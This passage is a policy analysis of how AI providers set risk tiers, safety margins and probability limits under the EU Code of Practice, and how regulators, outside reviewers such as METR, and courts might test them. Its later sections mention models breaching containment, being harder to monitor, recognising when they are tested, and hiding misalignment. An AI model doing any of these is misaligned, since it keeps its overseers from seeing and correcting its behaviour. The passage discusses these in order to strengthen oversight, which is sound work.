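The provider first writes acceptance criteria into its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. For each risk, it defines systemic risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. The provider may also include the model's propensities (what it tends to do), risk estimates or other metrics. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

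A provider might define three capability tiers for biological weapons. The model answers textbook questions about pathogens at the first tier, helps beginners complete half of a set of laboratory tasks at the second, and helps them complete all of the tasks at the third. The provider may use other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk, and never for the four risks that every signatory must consider. Biological attack is one of those four, so the provider has to use capability tiers for it, whatever its expert panel estimates.

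Next, the provider must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether risks are acceptable, and why this method ensures that each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. It also describes in broad terms the safeguards it would need at each tier. Reaching a tier does not automatically make a risk unacceptable. For example, the provider could plan to release a second-tier model to the public with strict filters, and a third-tier model only to vetted laboratories.

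The provider then applies its criteria to the model with a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues list three kinds of uncertainty that the margin must take into account:

- the sources of risk, for instance because the model may become more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for instance because testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability;
- the safeguards, which users may get around or disable.

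The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size or unit. In the laboratory example, the provider might treat a model as second-tier once beginners complete 35% of the tasks instead of 50%. A provider that knew its testers usually missed a third of a model's ability would need a margin of about that size just to cover the missed ability, and more to cover later improvements or broken safeguards.

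Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon will not be, then before proceeding it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment. The rule also covers a provider's own use of a model before release, which matters because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

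The provider reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report. In it, the provider must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and identify the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The provider must also state whether outsiders influenced the decision. Because the provider is judging itself against a standard it wrote, the AI Office has to examine the standard as well as the result.

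### The role left for an elicited probability

The provider's 0.5% cannot be a tier by itself, because a tier defined only as "more than 1% a year" would describe a state of the world, including how many terrorists there are, rather than a capability of the model. The provider could attach the probability to a capability, but the effect would depend on whether the tier required both conditions or either one. If the third tier required both that beginners complete all the laboratory tasks and that a panel put the yearly risk above 1%, a panel estimate of 0.5% would keep even a very capable model below the tier. If either condition were enough, the panel's estimate could only make the rule stricter.

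Measure 4.1 permits both wordings. The first would be much harder to justify, because it would excuse a measured capability on the basis of an untestable judgement.

Even a provider that leaves probabilities out of its tiers must consider its risk estimate when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This duty is weak, because a provider could record that its panel estimated 5%, explain why it distrusts the panel, and release the model because it had not reached the third tier. But the provider would have to defend that explanation to the AI Office, which would be hard if it had relied on the same panel when the estimate was 0.5%.

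Elicited probabilities are most useful for justifying the tiers. A test result shows what a model can do, but somebody still has to argue that models below the tier pose little enough risk. Ziosi and colleagues observe that capability thresholds, which use ability as a proxy for risk, capture whether a harm is possible but often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. A panel can connect ability to risk by estimating how many groups would use the ability and how often they would succeed. It can also suggest when the justification would no longer hold, for example if the number of groups seeking biological weapons doubled.

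Probabilities also help in judging overall systemic risk, because they can be added. If a provider puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.4% for each of four independent risks, each is below a limit of 0.5%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.6%. Nobody can add a score on a hacking test to a score on a laboratory test in this way. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and either omit the total or leave it implicit. But adding works only for comparable harms, and there is no obvious way to weigh a probability of mass deaths against a probability that AI will damage trust in elections.

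### One panel and a 1% limit

Suppose the provider's criteria limit the probability of the attack to 1% a year. Its experts' combined estimate of the true yearly probability has a median of 0.5% and a 90% interval from 0.05% to 5%. The analyst represents this uncertainty with a lognormal curve, which means the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve.

Each end of the interval is a factor of ten from the median, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. The standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is therefore

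σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40.

The mean of a lognormal curve is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which gives

0.5% × e^(0.98) ≈ 1.3%.

The 1% limit is twice the median, which puts it ln(2) / 1.40 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations above the centre on a log scale. About 31% of the curve lies beyond that point, so the experts in effect assign a 31% chance to the true probability exceeding 1%. Whether the model passes depends on the decision rule.

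| Rule for passing | Panel's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The median is below 1% | 0.5% | Pass |
| The mean is below 1% | 1.3% | Fail |
| The chance of exceeding 1% is at most one in three | 31% | Pass |
| The chance of exceeding 1% is at most one in 20 | 31% | Fail |

The mean is the right single figure for the chance of an attack next year. Experts who think the yearly probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% should give an attack a 2.55% chance, the average of the two. By the same reasoning, the panel in the example gives an attack next year a 1.3% chance, and a provider that reports 0.5% as "the probability" understates its own experts' belief by a factor of almost three.

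The mean depends heavily on the part of the curve about which the experts said least. About 40% of it comes from values above 5%, but the panel said only that there is a one in 20 chance that the true value is that high. The analyst's choice of curve determined how that chance was spread across those values. If the analyst had cut the curve off at 0.05% and 5%, the mean would have been about 0.9%, and the model would have passed. A provider that uses the mean should therefore ask its experts directly about the extreme values and show the result under more than one curve.

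Rules based on the chance of exceeding the limit depend less on the far tail, but someone has to choose the confidence level, and that choice acts as a safety margin. With this much uncertainty, requiring 95% confidence that the true value is below 1% amounts to multiplying the median by ten before comparing it with the limit. Multiplying by two instead would put the panel's 0.5% exactly at the limit. US nuclear regulators examine a case more closely as it nears a boundary, as Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains, so that a tiny difference in the estimate doesn't decide the outcome. An AI provider could write a similar grey zone into its criteria.

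Two providers with the same model, experts and limit could thus reach opposite verdicts because one used the median rule and the other the mean. Fixing the rule in advance prevents a provider from looking at the four results and picking one that passes, but it does not ensure that the rule is a good one.

The Code partly requires this. The Framework must describe the acceptance criteria and how the provider will use them, and a provider that promises only to keep its estimate "below 1%" has arguably not described how it will use the limit. But the provider can confirm its Framework as late as two weeks before it puts the model on the market, when it may already have the panel's answers. It can also update the Framework later, though each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why, and the AI Office must receive the new version within five business days. A provider that switched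 from the mean to the median after a bad result would therefore have to disclose the switch to the AI Office and record its reasons.

The limit also has to specify which risk the provider measures. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers increasingly assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, and that they use different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases add up. If a provider accepts any model that raises the risk by no more than 20% over its predecessor, a yearly risk of 0.5% could grow to about 1.5% after six releases, even though every release passed. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before capable models existed, would prevent this, but it becomes harder to estimate each year.

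### Scenarios nobody modelled

So far the example has assumed that the panel's belief covers every route to the attack. But if the 0.5% comes from a risk model, it covers only the scenarios the analyst chose to include. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.) reports a concern from the authors' workshop that, for this reason, many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on total risk. It adds that there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has good catalogues of attack methods, and worse for loss of control, which has no historical cases to start from.

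Suppose the provider models three scenarios, with yearly probabilities of 0.1%, 0.15% and 0.25%, and adds them to get 0.5%. If these scenarios make up half of the real risk, the total is 1%, which is exactly the limit. If they make up a third, the total is 1.5%, which is over the limit. To call the risk acceptable, the provider has to know that its scenarios cover at least half of the real risk, and the risk model contains no information about that.

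A total that covers only some scenarios is a lower bound on the risk only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high. SaferAI, for example, assumes unrestricted attackers and unchanging defenders, which raises its figures. A total can therefore leave out most routes to harm and still overstate the risk. The provider cannot assume that the two errors cancel, because it does not know the size of either.

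Jackson and colleagues conclude that analysts should judge a risk model by its intended use. A lower bound or a rough direction may be enough to find the most dangerous pathways, decide which safeguards to build first, or identify the most important uncertainties. Setting or enforcing a threshold, or giving an assurance of safety, calls for conservative assumptions and an upper bound or worst case. The decision under Measure 4.1 belongs to this second group of uses.

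The workshop's participants also expected the field to need several risk models. A model for checking whether a risk exceeds a threshold can be simple and repeatable, while a model for choosing safeguards has to represent how each safeguard interrupts an attack. When several models give different estimates of the total risk but rank the safeguards in the same order, Jackson and colleagues treat the shared ranking as a useful signal.

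Missing scenarios can distort even the ranking of safeguards. Suppose a filter on the AI model's answers would cut the modelled risk from 0.5% to 0.2%, while better protection against theft would cut it only to 0.4%. The filter looks three times as useful. But suppose the analyst left out a scenario, carrying a further 1% risk, in which a state steals the AI model and removes the filter. Protection against theft might then easily prevent more attacks than the filter. An incomplete risk model supports a ranking only if the safeguards would affect the missing scenarios in much the same way as the modelled ones.

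A provider can try to build an upper bound in other ways. It can ask the panel for the probability of an attack by any route, including unlisted ones. The experts will be guessing about the unlisted routes, but a guess of 0.3% is more informative than the zero that the risk model implicitly assigns to them. The provider can also look for a step that every route requires. If all biological attacks require someone to grow the pathogen, and the AI model gives no help with that, the AI model cannot contribute to that step in any scenario, listed or not.

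The second method is the best argument for the Code's requirement of capability tiers. If a model clearly lacks a skill that an attack requires, it is safe in that respect even if the analysts failed to think of every scenario. This argument holds only while the model lacks the skill and the tests can be trusted to show it. Once a model has passed the tier, the provider must rely on its safeguards and on few people attempting an attack, and any scenarios the analysts missed matter again.

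### Proposals for setting thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024 that companies use probability limits to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. The Code has a similar structure, and Anderljung vice-chaired one of the working groups that drafted it.

Suppose a panel judges that the yearly risk of an attack would be 0.3% if a model let 20% of beginners finish a laboratory protocol, 0.9% if it let 40% finish, and 2% if it let 60% finish. With a 1% limit, the provider could place its tier at 40%. If it placed the tier at 20% instead, the panel's estimate could be too low by a factor of three and the actual risk there would still be 0.9%, below the limit. The provider then runs the laboratory test on each new model, without waiting months for another panel.

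Setting the 20% tier from the panel's estimates seems the most practical use of an elicited probability under Measure 4.1, because the panel's judgement supplies the justification that the Code asks for, while the release decision depends on something testers can measure. But it also hides the panel's errors. In two years, people may remember the tier but not the three guesses behind it, even though the number of attackers may have doubled. The provider would therefore need to date the estimates and repeat the elicitation when the assumptions change.

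Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), at the University of California, Berkeley, want probabilities to play a larger part. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the chance of crossing a threshold. The network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as how convincing AI-written phishing messages are, and arrows show which quantities influence others. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it.

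A network with three nodes is enough to show the method. Let the chance that a model writes expert-quality phishing messages be 40%, and the chance that defenders adapt slowly be 50%, independently. Experts judge that phishing losses would become intolerable with a probability of 50% if both are true, 10% if only one is true, and zero if neither is. The overall probability is

0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 10% = 15%.

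If a test then shows that the model writes expert-quality messages, the probability rises to 30%. Unlike a fixed capability threshold, the network's estimate also changes with evidence about defenders. If that evidence shows they adapt quickly, the probability falls from 30% to 10%.

The network can combine expert judgement with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. If an expert's 10% counts as 20 observations and researchers then see 24 successes in 80 real trials, the combined estimate is 26 in 100, or 26%. The Berkeley group suggests basing the number of observations on the expert's confidence. This is risky because established specialists in other fields have often given ranges that were much too narrow. If a more confident expert's 10% counted as 200 observations, the same trials would raise the estimate only to about 16%.

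The Berkeley group acknowledges that data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse, that a network becomes obsolete unless someone maintains it, and that defining what is intolerable is a social question rather than a statistical one. Its sample threshold includes the phrase "rapid or dramatic shift", which is vague in the way the group criticises elsewhere. If the estimated chance of intolerable losses were 15%, somebody would still have to make the main decision, which is whether 15% is too high.

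*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, relies on test scores instead. It proposes two triggers, one based on a model's general capabilities and the other on its performance on safety benchmarks that test for specific harmful behaviour. All models would take inexpensive capability tests and be screened for manipulation and loss of control. Those that scored highly, raised concerns or were meant for high-risk uses would then take more expensive tests on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Vanschoren suggests that authorities review the benchmarks about every six months.

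These triggers are meant to identify which models the Act should treat as posing systemic risk, not to determine whether a risk is acceptable. A provider would have difficulty using them for the second purpose, because a benchmark failure rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of harm. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a benchmark of prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. At a 10% failure rate, a person who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one such answer, but most such answers will never lead to an attack. Converting the failure rate into a probability of harm would require expert judgement again.

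Vanschoren points out that a model can score below the best systems on general tests and still be able to help with a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon, so a capability tier has to measure the specific dangerous skill. A provider that used a general score as its tier would lose the method's main advantage, which is that if a model lacks a skill, every scenario requiring that skill is ruled out, including those nobody listed.

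### What providers do now

Most of the leading companies had published safety frameworks that use capability thresholds before the Code existed. The table shows the cyberattack thresholds that Jackson and colleagues in the Berkeley group compared in January 2026.

| Company | What a model at the threshold could do | Number in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important software flaws | None |
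| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta | Find and exploit flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find | One month |
| Magic | Make it much cheaper for an expert to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure | Tenfold cost reduction |

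The numbers that do appear describe ability or severity, and none is a probability of harm. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest, since "expected harm" is probability multiplied by severity, but it gives no figure for either. xAI defines a catastrophic event by its severity, as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. The company later dropped this figure, and the Berkeley group could not find out why.

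The Berkeley group mainly objects that these thresholds treat risk as yes-or-no, use undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and often compare a new model with existing AI instead of a world without it. It also thinks companies focus too much on spectacular new attacks and may overlook gradual improvements in ordinary ones. A panel's estimate could help with the first two objections. If "significant" meant that a panel expected yearly losses from ransomware to rise by at least half, outsiders could argue about whether half was the right figure.

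Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For the more dangerous Critical threshold, the same condition also applies during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The rule identifies who decides, but one leader could take "sufficiently minimized" to mean a yearly risk of 1% and another could take it to mean 0.01%.

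In May 2026 OpenAI added a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both the public summary of the framework that the Code requires and OpenAI's framework under California's law. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The AI Office has a right to the unredacted version of a signatory's framework, so it can ask what "sufficiently minimized" means even if the public cannot.

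Anthropic has changed how it decides that a risk is acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. A model that had passed the threshold needed the stronger safeguards before deployment. The required gap works as a safety margin, but without a stated distance, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had kept to it.

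In February, Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially rewritten one, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets rules for the reports' contents, publication and external review.

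External review improves on a company's private judgement even without a probability, but it is more useful with one. If a company says only that a risk is "low", reviewers can question the evidence but cannot show that the risk exceeds the company's own limit. If the company instead reports a limit of 1% and a mean estimate of 0.4%, reviewers who estimate 2% can say that the model should have failed.

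Other companies show the same pattern. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers stop a release when a model crosses a capability threshold, while others treat the threshold as one in a series of levels that call for stronger safeguards. Two companies could therefore report that a model had crossed a "critical" threshold and mean different things. Developers also often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents require.

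Ziosi and colleagues also describe a growing interest in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them for some risks. In the more ambitious versions, the developer would argue that the probability of catastrophe during deployment is below a set limit. A panel's estimate could be part of the evidence. But engineers developed safety cases for mature systems whose dangers they largely understood, and a safety case cannot rule out a failure that nobody has thought of. A provider that bases its safety case on its panel's estimate of 0.5% would need to explain why scenarios the panel did not list do not add another 0.5%.

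## How the AI Office and the courts can test an elicited figure

A signatory reports its 0.5% estimate to the AI Office in the Model Report. The Office can accept the estimate, ask for more evidence or examine the model itself. If the Commission orders the provider to restrict the model, the provider can challenge the order in court, and the judges will want to know what evidence supports it.

### Powers and first requests

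The Commission, acting largely through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the main powers by their place in the AI Act:

- Article 91: demanding documents and information;
- Article 92: evaluating a model and obtaining access to it;
- Article 93: requiring corrective measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model;
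- Article 101: fining providers.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Office asks for all of a provider's estimates of a risk, the provider might report a panel that estimated 0.5% and leave out another that estimated 5%. The Commission could then fine the provider for a misleading answer without proving which panel was right.

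An order to change or withdraw a model is harder to justify. Under Article 93, the Commission can require new safeguards when its evaluation of a model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Office would need expert judgement to estimate the probability of an attack from such an evaluation, just as the provider did. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but leaves open whether they may also estimate that probability.

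The Office has few people for this work. Days before its enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use them had 36 people. If every signatory submits an estimate for each of the four mandatory risks, the unit will have dozens of estimates to examine, along with all the test results.

The Scientific Panel's independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, advise the Office and can alert it to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel was still defining its first projects on 23 November, which cover evaluations and the main categories of systemic risk.

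The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the provider's response to outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. She did not mention in that article how providers estimate probabilities. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

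The Scientific Panel contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, and about what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. A provider whose experts had put the yearly chance of a containment breach at 1% before the summer would now have to give a new figure or defend the old one.

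The European Commission has also begun publishing studies on how to interpret the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8, which requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risk. The study deals with who must answer for a risk decision, but not with how to estimate the risk, which other parts of the Code cover.

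### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.2 covers the provider's reasons for accepting the risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to report the analysis behind them, including its risk estimates, risk modelling results, assumptions about how people will use the model, and evaluation results.

The provider must also compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, which makes part of the estimate testable. If a panel puts the risk at 5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them, it is assuming that the safeguards remove nine-tenths of the risk. Testers who get past the safeguards in half of their attempts would have good reason to doubt that assumption.

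The table lists what a reviewer would need in order to examine an elicited probability, and how much of that the Code requires the provider to report.

| Item | Problem it could reveal | Must the Model Report include it? |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate and the risk model's results | Missing routes to harm | Yes (Measure 7.3) |
| Who chose and paid the experts | A panel picked for its optimism | Not expressly |
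| Wording of the questions | Experts who answered different questions | Not expressly |
| Evidence given to the experts | Missing or one-sided test results | Partly: evaluation results, but not what the experts saw |
| Results on questions with known answers | Overconfident experts | Not expressly |
| Each expert's answers and reasons | A 5% hidden behind a median of 0.5% | Not expressly, though the provider must justify its description of the risk |
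| Effect of changing each factor | A total that depends on one guess | Partly: the comparison with and without safeguards |
| Events that would trigger a revision | An estimate that has gone out of date | Yes (Measure 7.2) |

The AI Office has a good argument for obtaining the items marked "not expressly". Measure 7.3 calls for any information relevant to understanding the results of the risk analysis, and nobody can understand a panel's median without knowing what question the experts were asked. The Office can also request the items under Article 91. But if the provider never asked the experts test questions, there are no scores to obtain, so the Office would do better to announce what it expects before providers convene their panels.

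Ten test questions, as in Cooke's classical model, can identify an expert whose ranges deserve little trust. If the provider multiplied four numbers to get its 0.5%, and its limit is 1% a year, a reviewer can also change one number at a time and check whether the result exceeds the limit.

| Factor | Value used | Plausible range | Yearly probability across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 2 | 1 to 10 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
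| Chance of obtaining the materials | 5% | 3% to 8% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Chance of completing the laboratory work | 10% | 5% to 18% | 0.25% to 0.9% |
| Chance that police fail to stop the group | 50% | 40% to 60% | 0.4% to 0.6% |

Only the number of groups can push the total over the limit by itself, so the Office should ask the experts how they arrived at two groups a year and spend less time asking about the police. With the other values unchanged, the estimate reaches 1% at four groups a year. The provider could therefore promise to repeat the exercise if intelligence agencies identify a third group, a precise trigger that would be much easier to enforce than "a significant change in the threat".

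### When the provider pays for the estimate

A provider can get a favourable number without anyone lying. Suppose that, depending on who takes part, a panel is equally likely to answer 0.3%, 1% or 3%. A provider that commissions one panel has a one in three chance of getting 0.3%. If it commissions three and reports only the lowest answer, the chance is

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%.

Medical regulators faced a similar problem with drug trials and now expect companies to register each trial before it starts. A provider could likewise tell the AI Office about each panel, its members and its questions before the experts answer.

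The conflict of interest in expert panels also arises in AI safety evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that claims about AI safety rely on evaluations by AI companies or by evaluators they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund their work.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit do not choose or pay them. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could copy the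 random assignment and the common fund but not the rechecking, because nobody can check a 0.5% probability estimate by taking a better measurement.

Rules on conflicts of interest have to cover more than current employment. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has an independence standard that includes an employment check. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator may soften a report to be invited back. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could protect companies more than the public.

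The AI Office is developing criteria for outside evaluators who test models. The plan it presented in July would score them on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office could apply the same criteria to people who estimate probabilities, but the Code does not require a provider to use outsiders for those estimates.

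An independent panel mainly corrects for the provider's choice of experts, but it can still repeat the provider's mistakes if it works only from the provider's evidence. If two teams each make the estimate, as in the two American earthquake studies, the Office could therefore give one the provider's evidence and ask the other to assemble its own.

A public body could instead combine several risk models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published forecasts of deaths that combined models from many research groups, and these were more consistently accurate than most of the individual models. The forecasters could check their results every week, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes. Combining AI risk models would therefore be more useful for revealing disagreement among them than for proving their accuracy.

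A public body would be most useful for estimating the factors that are the same for every provider. The number of groups trying to make a biological weapon does not depend on whose model they use, and intelligence agencies know more about it than any company does. The body could estimate that number once, using secret information, and give every provider the same range. Each provider would then estimate how much its own model helps and how well its safeguards work, which testers can at least partly check. In the example above, the provider would no longer make the most influential guess. It would also mean that 36 people would not have to examine the same guess in every report.

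### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers models up to 15 July, is the closest public example of a company's risk judgement that outsiders have examined. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

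Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims and states most of them in words rather than numbers. Claim 3, for example, is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere but has gone unnoticed by Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim. Anthropic concludes from two of them that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

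Whether these lines of evidence add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each line of evidence would by itself move a person from even odds to that figure. If all four are independent, together they bring the probability down to about 1%, but if they all share one weakness, they may justify a figure not much lower than the 20% that the strongest supports. That weakness could be evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic lists the possibility that it is more common than believed among the report's limitations.

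Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

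How long a low rating stays justified depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a more capable successor with the same safeguards may be safe too, but if it is safe because it cannot do much harm, each gain in capability weakens the justification. A provider that gave METR's reason, limited capability, in a Model Report would have to list a gain in capability among the conditions under which its justification fails.

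Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. An estimate has a serious defect if the method behind it could miss a higher risk. Suppose a company's process would report low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who began at even odds should be only about 58% confident that the risk is low after reading such a report. The AI Office could ask a provider that reports a figure of 0.5% what its panel would have answered if the true figure were 5%.

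METR describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

Reviews of another part of Anthropic's reports, on the danger that AI would automate research and development, went differently. In February, Anthropic called that risk very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that claim. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

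The public cannot fully check that agreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations. The AI Office is better placed to check it, because it can demand such evidence under Article 91 and keep it confidential.

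Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. This criticism is more persuasive about METR's power than about its honesty, since METR published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic while the company held a veto.

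Newer access terms partly meet the objection. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The AI Office is considering similar arrangements, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on them. Unlike a company's promise, a legal right of access would answer Gyges's point about authority.

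### Precaution in the EU courts

The leading EU case on precaution concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council of the EU banned it in December 1998 because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the product. Pfizer, the only producer, challenged the Council's ban in court.

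In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that authorities may take preventive measures before anyone has fully proved the danger, provided the data available at the time adequately support the concern, but may not base them on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. They must first get a scientific assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allow, from competent, independent experts who work transparently.

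The court held that experts assess the risk, while the political institutions decide what level of risk is unacceptable to society. The Council could therefore depart from its scientific committee's opinion, but only for reasons of comparable scientific quality. The judges checked the antibiotic ban for manifest errors rather than deciding whether they would have imposed it themselves, which gave the Council considerable freedom.

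Later cases kept this approach. In *Gowan* (C-77/09, 2010), a fungicide case, the Court of Justice accepted restrictions where the evidence was insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, provided that real harm remained likely if the risk materialised. In 2018 the General Court upheld restrictions on three insecticides that could harm bees, and the Court of Justice rejected Bayer's appeal in 2021. But on the same day as its 2018 ruling, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of imposing them.

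In *Blaise* (C-616/17, 2019), the Court of Justice accepted that a pesticide maker seeking approval may supply the safety studies for its own product, since it has to prove that the product is safe. But the court held that authorities must also consider the most reliable independent evidence, and must not always give the maker's studies the most weight. A figure from an expert panel that a provider chose and paid for resembles the maker's studies.

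### The Benzene decision

In 1980, the US Supreme Court ruled on a different kind of statute in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Two years earlier, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. OSHA had evidence of leukaemia at much higher exposures and assumed that no exposure was safe. The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four.

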